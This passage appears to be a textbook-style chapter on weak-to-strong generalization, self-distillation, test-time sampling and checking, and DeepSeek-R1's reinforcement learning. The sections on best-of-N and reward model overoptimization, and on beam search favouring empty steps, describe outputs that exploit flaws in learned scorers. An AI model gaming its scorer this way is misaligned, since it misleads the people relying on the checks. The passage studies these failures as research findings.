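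### A bound based on disagreement

A student that ignores an irrelevant feature cannot copy mistakes that depend on it. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this observation into a general bound:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

where the disagreement is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's. The bound holds if the student finds the closest match to the teacher, measured by squared error, within a *convex* class of functions that contains the true one. A class is convex if any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it. Linear models with fixed features qualify, because averaging two of them gives another linear model.

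Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0, the teacher's are 0.8 and 0.6, and the two features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher's error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40. A student that uses only the first feature matches the teacher best with a coefficient of 0.8. Their disagreement is then 0.6² = 0.36, and the student's error is 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the teacher's error minus the disagreement.

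The proof treats functions as points in space. Let T be the teacher, S the student and F the true function, and let |T − S|² be the average squared difference between the predictions of T and S. Since S and F are both in the convex class, so is every point on the line between them. At a small fraction h of the way from S to F, the squared distance to T is

|T − S|² − 2h⟨T − S, F − S⟩ + h²|F − S|²,

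where the angle brackets stand for the average product of the two differences. This cannot be less than |T − S|², because S is the closest point in the class to T. When h is tiny, the last term is negligible, so the average product cannot be positive. In geometric terms, the angle at S between the directions to T and F is at least 90 degrees. It follows that

|T − F|² = |T − S|² + |S − F|² − 2⟨T − S, F − S⟩ ≥ |T − S|² + |S − F|².

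This is Pythagoras's theorem with an inequality, and rearranging it gives the bound.

If the class does not contain the true function, the student may disagree with the teacher because the student is wrong. If the teacher is perfect, every disagreement is the student's error. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles of their strong and weak models, the disagreement matched the accuracy lost. The bound needs extra error terms if the class only comes close to the true function or the student has a limited number of labels.

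Without convexity, the student's closest match to the teacher can be further from the truth than the teacher is. Suppose the true value is 0, the teacher predicts 0.6, and the student can predict only 0 or 1. The student predicts 1 because it is closer to 0.6, so its squared error is 1, while the teacher's is 0.36. But in simulations with three non-convex classes, Charikar and colleagues found that the gain still closely matched the disagreement.

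The bound also doesn't cover classification, where the kind of mistake matters as well as the amount of disagreement. It therefore doesn't apply directly to the GPT-4 experiments, which used classification tasks and usually fine-tuned the whole network.

Charikar and colleagues tested the bound on models that predict properties of molecules, such as solubility. The teachers were small transformers, and the student was a larger one that had been pre-trained for longer. The student's gain was close to its disagreement with the teacher. The researchers then used the bound to choose among eight teachers, picking the one with the lowest value of teacher error minus disagreement. This identified the best student on two of three datasets. On the third, it picked a student with an error of 5.00 when the best had 3.84. Some of the calculated bounds were negative, and a squared error cannot be negative,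 so the extra error terms were not negligible.

A larger model can be the weaker one in this sense. In another simulation, with little pre-training data, a two-layer network learned better features than an eight-layer one. When the two-layer network taught the eight-layer one, the student did worse than its teacher.

The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement when the student's class contains the teacher's function, because the closest match is then an exact copy and the disagreement is zero. Large networks can often copy their teachers, so their gains need another explanation.

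### Stopping before the student copies the mistakes

One explanation is that training stops before the student has fully copied its teacher. Medvedev and colleagues analysed this in 2025 using *random feature networks*, which have two layers. The first layer keeps its random starting weights, and training changes only the output weights. They proved that a student much wider than its teacher can outperform it if training stops early, even when the teacher is as good as its size allows. They also proved that the student's error cannot be lower than the square of the teacher's error, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1.

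Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, show that a student's error can shrink in proportion to this square. Their student starts at zero and learns different components of the teacher's function at different speeds. After training for a time t, it has learned a fraction

1 − e^(−ψt)

of each component, where ψ is the component's learning speed. At t = 5, the student has learned 99% of a component with ψ = 1 but only 5% of one with ψ = 0.01. If the true function consists of fast components and the teacher's mistakes are mostly in slow ones, stopping here leaves out most of the mistakes. With unlimited training, the student would copy them all and have the same error as the teacher.

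To see where the square comes from, suppose the true function is a single component of size 1 and the teacher's error is 0.1. A least-squares fit with this error recovers 90% of the component. The missing 10% contributes 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the other 0.09 comes from components that the true function doesn't have. Early stopping can filter out the 0.09, but nothing in the student's training can restore the missing 10%, so the student's error is at least 0.01.

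Functions with several components are harder. If the teacher is too small to learn one of them, the student cannot recover it from the teacher's labels, and early stopping may reduce the error by at most a constant factor. Even if the teacher can learn every component, the best time to stop may differ between them. In one of Oliveira and Paquette's examples, with d input dimensions, the teacher's error shrinks like 1/d³ and the best student's like 1/d⁵, whereas squaring the teacher's error would give 1/d⁶. Choosing a good stopping time therefore requires some knowledge of the task. The results also assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones, which simulations support but nobody has proved for this two-stage training.

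### A student with no built-in advantage

In all these examples, the student has a better penalty, better features or a well-chosen stopping time. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) show in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can outperform its teacher without any of these. Their teacher and student are linear models with the same p features. Both fit every training label exactly and, if many sets of coefficients do so, choose the smallest. Neither uses a penalty or stops early.

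If the student trains on at least p examples, the teacher's labels determine all its coefficients, and it becomes an exact copy. With fewer examples, many sets of coefficients fit the labels, and the student can use the set with the smallest sum of squares. Suppose the true coefficients are 1 and 0, the teacher's are 1 and 0.5, and the features are independent with variances of 9 and 1. The teacher's error is 0.5² = 0.25. The student sees one example, with feature values 3 and 1, which the teacher labels 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. The smallest coefficients that fit this label are 1.05 and 0.35. They give the student an error of 9 × 0.05² + 0.35² = 0.145, which is lower than the teacher's.

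The student beat the teacher because the example gave more information about the first feature, which varies more and matters more here. If both feature values had been 1, the student would have set both coefficients to 0.75, with an error of about 1.13. Whether the student wins on average depends on how many examples it sees. It loses too much of what the teacher got right if it sees too few, and it also copies the teacher's errors if it sees too many.

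The variances also have to differ. If they were all equal, training on m examples would on average keep the same share, m/p, of every part of the teacher's function. The student's expected error would then be a weighted average of the teacher's error and the error of always predicting zero. The student therefore could not beat any teacher that does better than predicting zero.

Zeinalpour and Najafi ran simulations with 400 features and a teacher trained on 200 noisy examples. When the features' variances fell off gradually, the student began to outperform the teacher at about 17 examples, and its advantage faded as the number of examples approached 400. When the variances fell off more steeply, the student needed about 38 examples. When the labels were also noisier, it outperformed the teacher with one or two examples, did worse with 3 to 29, and then outperformed it again with more. They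 also cite a 2025 study by Busbridge and colleagues that found a similar decline in language models. Beyond a certain point, adding teacher-labelled examples pushed the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was much larger than the teacher.

### The most accurate teacher may not be the most useful

Since a student filters out some errors and copies others, a teacher's accuracy is an incomplete guide to its usefulness. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split the error of a least-squares student with fixed features into two parts:

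student's error = A + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent,

where A is the error the student would have if it trained on the true function. If A is zero, a student whose teacher has an error of 3, all of which it can represent, also ends up with an error of 3. A less accurate teacher has an error of 5, but the student can represent only 1 of it, so the student's error is 1. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the teachers have the same average error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This fits an experimental finding by Goel and colleagues that students gained less from teachers whose mistakes resembled their own.

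Unlabelled data cannot always show which teacher is better. Li and Cai construct another example, in which two possible true functions are consistent with the same predictions from two teachers and their students. The first teacher and its student disagree by 1 in both cases. Under one function, the student's error is 1 higher than the teacher's, and under the other, it is 3 lower. For the second teacher, the results are reversed. Charikar and colleagues' bound avoids this ambiguity by assuming that the student can represent the true function. Without that assumption, choosing the better teacher requires some correct labels. Li and Cai work out how many, but they tested their results only on synthetic data and leave open how often a teacher's accuracy and usefulness diverge in practice.

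### Students of the same size as their teachers

Before the work on weak teachers, *Born-Again Neural Networks* (Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) reported that student networks consistently outperformed teachers with the same architecture on image and language tasks. Each "born-again" student started from new random weights and learned to predict both the correct labels and its teacher's full set of probabilities. Each student could then teach the next, but the gains diminished.

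The students also learned from the correct labels, so the teacher was not their only source of information. But the teacher had trained on the same labels, so its probabilities still added something. Furlanello and colleagues report that the probabilities for both the predicted category and the other categories had an effect.

Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, trained an image network on labelled photographs and used it to label 300 million more. A larger student then trained on both sets, with random changes to the images and to its own network, and became the next teacher. The final model was 88.4% accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, 2 percentage points above the previous best. On a harder set of photographs, it raised the best accuracy from 61.0% to 83.7%. The student had more capacity, more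 images, added noise and the original correct labels, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses linear regression to analyse students with weak, identical and strong teachers together. Training by small random steps leaves noise in the teacher's coefficients, and a student with a weak or identical teacher can gain by filtering out some of it. A strong teacher instead helps a smaller student pick out fine details that it could not tell from noise in the original data. That student may learn more than it would from the original labels but still be worse than its teacher.

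### Why repeated self-distillation eventually hurts

Self-distillation can help even when the student gets no new inputs and no correct labels. Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, studied a regression model that fits its training labels with a penalty, then replaces the labels with its own predictions and fits again. The labels can be divided into components, and each fit multiplies a component by

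d / (c + d),

where d is the component's strength under the model's inductive bias and c is the size of the penalty. Weak components shrink faster than strong ones, and the effect multiplies with each round.

Suppose the true function has size 1 and lies in a strong component (d = 9), while a weak component (d = 1) contains only noise of squared size 0.5. With c = 1, each fit keeps 90% of the strong component and 50% of the weak one.

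| Model | Strong component kept | Weak component kept | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fit (the teacher) | 90% | 50% | 0.135 |
| After 1 round of self-distillation | 81% | 25% | 0.067 |
| After 2 rounds | 73% | 13% | 0.081 |
| After 3 rounds | 66% | 6% | 0.120 |
| After 4 rounds | 59% | 3% | 0.168 |

The first round halves the error because it removes more noise than signal. After that, little noise is left, and each round mostly shrinks the true function. By the fourth round, the student is worse than the original teacher.

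Self-distillation differs from using a larger penalty from the start. In this example, no single fit can bring the error below about 0.087, because a penalty large enough to suppress the noise also shrinks the strong component too much. One round of self-distillation separates the two components more sharply. This finding is consistent with Moniri and Hassani's result that ridge students cannot beat a well-regularised teacher, because that result applies when all features have the same variance and the student trains on new inputs.

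Mobahi and colleagues adjust the penalty in each round so that the fit stays within a set error of its current labels. As the labels shrink, the penalty has to grow, so later rounds remove more. Eventually the labels are so small that predicting zero everywhere is within the permitted error, and the model collapses to zero. Their experiments with deep networks were consistent with this account, in which a few rounds reduce overfitting and further rounds cause underfitting.

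Deep networks do not always reach the harmful stage within a few rounds. In *Knowledge Distillation in Generations*, a 2018 paper on image networks, the first teacher learned to spread some probability over categories other than the most likely one. Its error on ImageNet was 32.5%, compared with 30.5% for a network trained in the usual way. The next five generations had errors of 30.3%, 30.1%, 29.9%, 29.8% and 29.6%. Accuracy often levelled off after a few generations in these experiments. The paper attributes this to the teachers again putting nearly all their probability on the most likely category.

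## Language models that sample many answers and check them

A language model can do better without further training if it uses more computation on each question. The simplest form of this test-time search is to sample many answers and keep the best one. The best answer can be much better than a typical one, but this only helps if there is a way to recognise it.

### The chance that one of many answers is right

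A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability p and the samples are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

With a 5% success rate, the chance that 50 samples are all wrong is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Pass@50 is therefore about 92%.

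The formula applies to one problem at a time, and applying it to an average success rate over many problems can be misleading. If a model has a 5% success rate on each of 100 problems, it will solve about 92 of them with 50 samples per problem. If it always solves five of the problems and never solves the other 95, its average is also 5%, but it will still solve only five with 50 samples per problem.

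Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured pass@k with up to 10,000 samples per problem. To estimate it from N samples of which c are correct, they calculated

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from N. This is the share of all groups of k samples that contain a correct one. If one of four samples is correct, three of the six possible pairs contain it, so the estimate of pass@2 is 50%. Putting the observed 25% success rate into the first formula would give 44%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

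DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% of the real software problems in SWE-bench Lite with one attempt per problem, and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. These models are now old, so their scores matter less than how much the scores rose with more attempts.

The 56% figure depends on using the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful attempt, and a programmer with a new bug may not have such tests. Tests can also be wrong. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests gave inconsistent results when run repeatedly on the same solution, although excluding these problems hardly changed the findings. In a set of programming-contest problems, the tests rejected known correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that Brown and colleagues could check.

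### Choosing without a reliable check

For many questions, there is no test to check the answers. One option is *majority voting*, which picks the most common final answer. As with the chess network trained on weak players, this removes errors that vary from answer to answer, but not errors that many answers share.

Another option is *best-of-N*, in which a learned scorer rates N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built such a scorer for grade-school mathematics. They fine-tuned a GPT-3 model on about 7,500 problems, sampled 100 solutions to each, and labelled each solution by whether its final answer was right. They then trained a second model to predict these labels.

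Neither method makes full use of a large number of samples. Brown and colleagues tested both on competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. As the number of samples per problem increased from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%, even with the selection method that improved most.

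Some of the correct samples could have been lucky guesses, since only the final answer had to match. To test this, the researchers read 105 solutions that reached the listed answer on easier problems. Over 90% used sound reasoning, so a better checker could in principle have recognised those as correct.

### Searching through partial answers

A system can also check an answer while the model is still writing it. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and each sampled step has a 50% chance of being right. A complete solution sampled in one go is right once in 1,024 attempts on average. With a reliable check after every step, the model could retry each step until it was right, which would take an average of two tries per step, or 20 tries for the whole solution.

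In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on competition mathematics with Google's PaLM 2. They first tried a step scorer trained on human ratings of GPT-4's solutions, but it too easily gave high scores to wrong answers from PaLM 2. They then trained one to predict how often PaLM 2 would reach the right answer from a given step, which makes the scorer a kind of value function.

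Their *beam search* samples several first steps, keeps those with the highest scores, and samples several continuations of each. With 16 candidates and a width of four, it keeps four and samples four continuations of each. *Lookahead search* also writes a few steps ahead before scoring each candidate, much as Samuel's checkers program did.

Beam search beat best-of-N when the budget was small, but the advantage faded as the budget grew. Lookahead generally did worst for the same amount of computation. On easy questions, more beam search lowered accuracy. Snell and colleagues found that search favoured solutions with repetitive, empty steps or with only one or two steps, apparently because the scorer gave them too high a score. Beam search helped on moderately hard questions, where the model rarely found the answer on its own. No method made much progress on the hardest fifth of questions.

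Alternatively, the model can revise its own work. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2 to write a series of attempts, each based on the previous ones. Accuracy rose along the series, but the model also turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones. Choosing among all the attempts, by voting or with the scorer, therefore worked better than taking the last one.

Newer *reasoning models* try, check and backtrack within one long text. A model might start a proof by induction, find that the first case fails, and switch to another method. Each part of the text can build on what came before, which isn't possible with independent samples. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to work this way, as DeepSeek-R1 shows.

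*Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared longer reasoning with majority voting on competition mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer reasoning needed less text to reach a given accuracy, but voting could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster because separate samples can run at the same time.

Longer reasoning can make a model much more accurate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* discusses charts in which 100 times more computation per answer raised accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition, from about 20% to about 80%. Its author is reluctant to draw strong conclusions because the charts have few data points and no numbers on the computation axis.

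### The gap between generating and verifying

All these methods depend on the checker being better at judging answers than the model is at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this with the *generation–verification gap*:

gap = accuracy after filtering by the checker − accuracy before filtering.

Suppose 40% of a model's samples are right, and the checker accepts 80% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. It accepts 32% + 18% = 50% of all samples, and 64% of those are right, so the gap in accuracy between accepted samples and all samples is 24 percentage points. If the checker accepted right and wrong samples equally often, the gap would be zero however many samples the model drew.

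In the experiments, each model judged its own answers. The table shows results for Qwen2, a family of open models, on factual questions and 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles. For factual questions, it shows the results from the better of two filters.

| Model size (parameters) | Factual accuracy | Factual gap (points) | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 | 0.6% | 0.04 |
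| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.07 |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

Checking barely helped models of any size with factual questions. Song and colleagues suggest this is because judging an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it, and a model either learned that fact in training or did not.

On Sudoku, checking its own answers nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy, from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the smaller models gained nothing. Sudoku should be ideal for this method because a finished grid is much easier to check than to fill in, but a task that is easy to check in principle may still be too hard for a particular model to check. On mathematics problems, the smallest models also could not improve their answers by checking them, while medium and large models could if they wrote out their reasoning before judging.

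When Song and colleagues used separate models to write and check answers, a stronger checker widened the gap, while a stronger writer narrowed it because its mistakes are harder to spot. Different ways of asking a model to check an answer often gave different results, and keeping only answers that passed several checks usually worked better than relying on one.

### When choosing harder makes the answer worse

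When the scorer is imperfect, drawing more samples can make the chosen answer less likely to be right. Suppose 30% of a model's answers are right and score 0.90, 69.9% are wrong in ordinary ways and score 0.20, and 0.1% contain a rare mistake that the scorer wrongly scores at 0.99. Best-of-N returns a right answer only if the samples include at least one right answer and none with the rare mistake, which happens with probability 0.999^N − 0.699^N.

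| Samples (N) | At least one answer is right | The chosen answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 96% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 90% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 37% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | less than 0.01% |

The scorer is right about 99.9% of individual answers, but best-of-N picks the answer with the highest score, and with enough samples that answer is wrong. Cobbe and colleagues saw a milder version of this. Their accuracy improved up to about 400 samples per problem and then fell, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the scorer had rated highly.

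One remedy is to add up the scores of all samples that share a final answer. With 1,000 samples in the example, the right answer would total about 300 × 0.90 = 270 points, while a wrong answer that fools the checker once would total only 0.99. This does not help if many samples share the wrong answer that fools the checker, or if the task, such as writing an essay, has no short final answer to compare.

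Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for replies to general instructions. People's judgements would have been too expensive to collect, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them and defined true quality. Smaller reward models learned from its choices between pairs of replies, and the researchers then used these to select the best of n replies. True quality first rose and then fell as n grew, following the formula

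true quality = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

The distance d measures how far selection has moved the system from its ordinary replies. The coefficient α reflects how much selection helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the scorer's errors erode that benefit. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, quality improves by 0.83 with 10 samples and by 1.00 with 100, but by only 0.66 with 60,000. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then confirmed that it held for up to 60,000.

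The fall in quality requires some kind of error other than ordinary random noise in the scores, such as the rare, large one in the example. If each score were true quality plus independent noise, both with the same bell-shaped distribution, half of any increase in score would on average be a real improvement. Selection would become less efficient, but quality would keep rising.

Larger scorers and more training data both raised the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much the data helps. In their model, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

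√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons the scorer learned from and K is d², the square of the distance in the earlier formula. When M is the limit, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles ln M but raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard of true quality, scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 8,192 replies per question. As the number of comparisons rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak closely followed the predicted curve. For the smallest scorer, a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. They have not yet tested the formula with human judgements.

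### What search is worth in chess and in language

One practitioner estimates that a chess network that searches 50 positions plays as well as a network about 30 times larger. The same practitioner estimates that choosing the best of 50 samples from a language model helps at most as much as making the model about twice as large.

The chess figure is plausible. If the trade-off Jones measured in Hex also held in chess, searching 50 positions would improve play about as much as multiplying training computation by 28. But the benefit of search varies between chess programs. A search of 400 simulations put AlphaZero 478 Elo points above its value network alone. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), 100 simulations added only 68 points to a language model trained to evaluate chess moves. Neither result includes the size of network that would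 play as well without search, so they cannot confirm the factor of 30.

Published results show that the language figure is not a general limit. Cobbe and colleagues found that choosing the best of 100 solutions improved accuracy about as much as making the model 30 times larger. A model with 6 billion parameters and a scorer outperformed one with 175 billion that gave a single answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the larger model took 26 times as much computation to train. However, writing and scoring 100 solutions with the smaller model takes roughly seven times as much computation as writing one with the larger model.

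Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* gives a lower rate for AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. Using about 32 times as much computation for sampling could substitute for a tenfold increase in training computation. At that rate, taking 50 samples instead of one would substitute for about a 14-fold increase. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports a similar tradeoff for difficult science questions. To score 70%, a model with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens (pieces of text) instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many.

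Part of the disagreement may come from what "larger" means. Developers often train a larger model on proportionally more text, so a model twice the size takes four times the computation to train. Using 14 times the computation would then produce a model only about 3.7 times larger, which is much closer to the practitioner's limit. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives a rule of thumb that 50 times as much computation per answer is equivalent to 7 to 50 times as much pre-training, or a model 2.7 to 7 times larger. The rule is not independent evidence, because it draws on the same AlphaCode analysis and on Jones's work.

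The limit does hold where checking is weak. On factual questions, filtering improved the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model by at most 0.8 points, while the 72-billion-parameter model was 12.4 points more accurate. If accuracy rises by the same amount with each doubling in size, the largest gain from filtering was equivalent to making the model only about 16% larger.

The value of sampling also depends on how often people will use the model. Snell and colleagues compared PaLM 2 with a model about 14 times larger, allowing each the same total computation for training and use. A smaller model saves computation in training, and it can spend the savings on its answers. If the larger model is M times the size, the smaller one can use

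M + 3 × (training tokens / answer tokens) × (M − 1)

times its usual computation per answer. Here, answer tokens are all the tokens the larger model would write over its lifetime. If it would write 0.16 times as many tokens as it trained on, the smaller model can spend about 258 times its usual amount on each answer. If it would write 22 times as many, the allowance falls to about 16 times. The smaller model generally won on easy questions or when it had a large allowance, and the larger one won on hard questions or when the allowance was small.

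Chess has several advantages that help explain the difference. The rules define every legal continuation, and the results of earlier simulations guide where the program searches next, whereas independently sampled answers don't build on earlier ones. Chess programs also search again before every move, so small improvements add up over a game. Best-of-N selects only once, after the model has completed its answers.

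Looking a few moves further can expose a chess network's mistakes, as it did for Samuel's checkers program. But when a language model's scorer misjudges an argument, there is often no later position that exposes the error. KataGo's search has a similar problem with ring-shaped groups of stones.

Unit tests and proof checkers give language models something closer to the rules of a game, but the model still has to produce a right answer before a checker can accept it. If the model's success rate is one in a million, even a perfect checker has only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding a right answer among 50 samples.

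## DeepSeek-R1 and learning from checked answers

Best-of-N uses a checker to choose an answer and leaves the model unchanged. A developer can instead train the model on the answers that passed, so that its first attempts improve. The model then has two teachers, the human text it imitated in pre-training and a checker that may contain only a list of correct final answers. The list doesn't show how to reach those answers, so the model has to find a method itself.

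### STaR: retraining on reasoning that worked

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, started with GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and a large set of questions with known answers. For commonsense questions, they gave the model only ten examples with written-out reasoning, which they took from an earlier study with small changes. They then repeated four steps:

1. The model writes reasoning and an answer for each question.
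2. The researchers keep the reasoning that ended in the right answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, they reveal the right answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. If the model succeeds, they keep this reasoning but delete the hint.
4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they kept and use the result in the next round.

Without the third step, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, so progress stops when it can't solve any new ones.

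The table shows accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions with five possible answers each.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, shown the worked examples | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% |
| STaR without the third step | 68.8% |
| STaR | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, fine-tuned on answers alone | 73.0% |

STaR used the same answers as the model that scored 60.0%. Apart from the ten worked examples, the additional training material was reasoning that the model itself had written. On grade-school mathematics, STaR raised accuracy from 5.8% to only 10.7%.

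The filter checks only the final answer, so bad reasoning can get through. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, and some of the reasoning that passed was just a claim that the chosen answer fitted the question. Sampling more varied answers made this worse. In arithmetic, the written steps eventually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

The method also needs some initial success to build on, and GPT-2 could not get started even on addition. Zelikman and colleagues took inspiration from Expert Iteration, where each better Hex network produced a stronger search for the next network to learn from. They note that their own "expert", the answer key, is fixed.

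### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

The Chinese company DeepSeek dropped the worked examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which started from a pre-trained model with 671 billion parameters and was then trained only with reinforcement learning. The prompt required it to write its reasoning before its answer but gave no example of good reasoning.

DeepSeek used simple rules to set the reward. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the model's final answer with the known one, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The model also received a reward for separating its reasoning from its answer in the required format. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because they are hard to check.

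The training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), compares each answer with other answers to the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 answers per question, and each received an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers, all in the right format, and only one is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Training makes every token of the right answer more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages, whereas STaR discarded wrong answers.

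A correct answer counts for more when correct answers are rare. If only one answer in 16 is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The model therefore learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. For each answer, training tries to increase

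min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − β × D.

A is the advantage, and r is the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε were 0.2, a right answer would stop affecting training once its probability had risen by 20%. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small β of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from its starting point over a long training run.

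### Accuracy, length and readability

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. A majority vote over 16 answers raised it to 86.7%. Both results are well above the human competitors' average score, though those competitors did not directly teach the model.

The reasoning also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. After 8,200 steps, the developers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

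The model may have seen such reasoning before. DeepSeek acknowledges that its pre-training text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. To check whether this mattered, the company applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first commercial reasoning model. It then scored 22.3% on the same competition, while its developers' instruction-tuned version scored 7.9%. Long reasoning from other models therefore isn't necessary for a gain, though it may have made the gain larger.

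The starting model matters too. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve performance on the AIME. These models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, the company collected thousands of examples of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's successful reasoning, which people and another model rewrote in a more natural style. A version fine-tuned on these examples scored only 59.0% on the AIME, a score DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%, and further training raised it to 79.8%. DeepSeek-R1 also solved 75% of the 2025 problems, which appeared after its training, so it had not simply memorised the answers.

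### Students of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek then fine-tuned smaller models from other companies on about 800,000 examples, most of them checked reasoning from its own training process. These students learned only by imitation, with no reinforcement learning of their own.

| Model | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Student with 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Student with 32 billion | 72.6% |
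| Model with 32 billion, reinforcement learning instead of imitation | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% |

No student matched DeepSeek-R1, but even the smallest did better than GPT-4o, which scored 9.3%. The 32-billion-parameter model did far better after copying a strong teacher than after more than 10,000 steps of learning from its own checked answers. DeepSeek nevertheless argues that going beyond human intelligence may require stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning, since distillation needs a teacher that already has the ability.

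### What is missing compared with AlphaGo Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero and AlphaGo Zero share a basic loop. The model makes attempts, fixed rules decide which succeed, and training on the results leads to better attempts. But AlphaGo Zero searches before every move, and its network learns to copy the move the search selects, which is usually better than the network's own choice. DeepSeek-R1-Zero has no search to copy and learns only from which of its own complete answers succeeded.

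This makes credit much less precise. If a right answer contains a false start that the model later corrects, GRPO reinforces the false start along with the correction. REINFORCE had the same weakness in Hex. Averaged over many answers, GRPO still reinforces useful steps, because they occur more often in right answers than in wrong ones.

GRPO also has no value function. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains one, which is a second network that predicts the eventual reward from a partly written answer. This network is usually about as large as the model, and the reward is hard to predict because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. In DeepSeek's tests on mathematics, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but nearly matched it after careful tuning, so the main advantage of leaving out the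 value network is that training needs fewer computing resources.

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search. A language model has far more possible continuations than a chess player has moves, so the researchers limited how far each branch could expand, and the search got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also could not train a value network accurate enough to guide the search and improve from round to round. They say these failures do not prove that the approach cannot work.

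Long reasoning partly makes up for the lack of a search tree, because the model can backtrack within a single text. GPT-4o rarely does this, and taking a majority vote over 64 of its answers raised its AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

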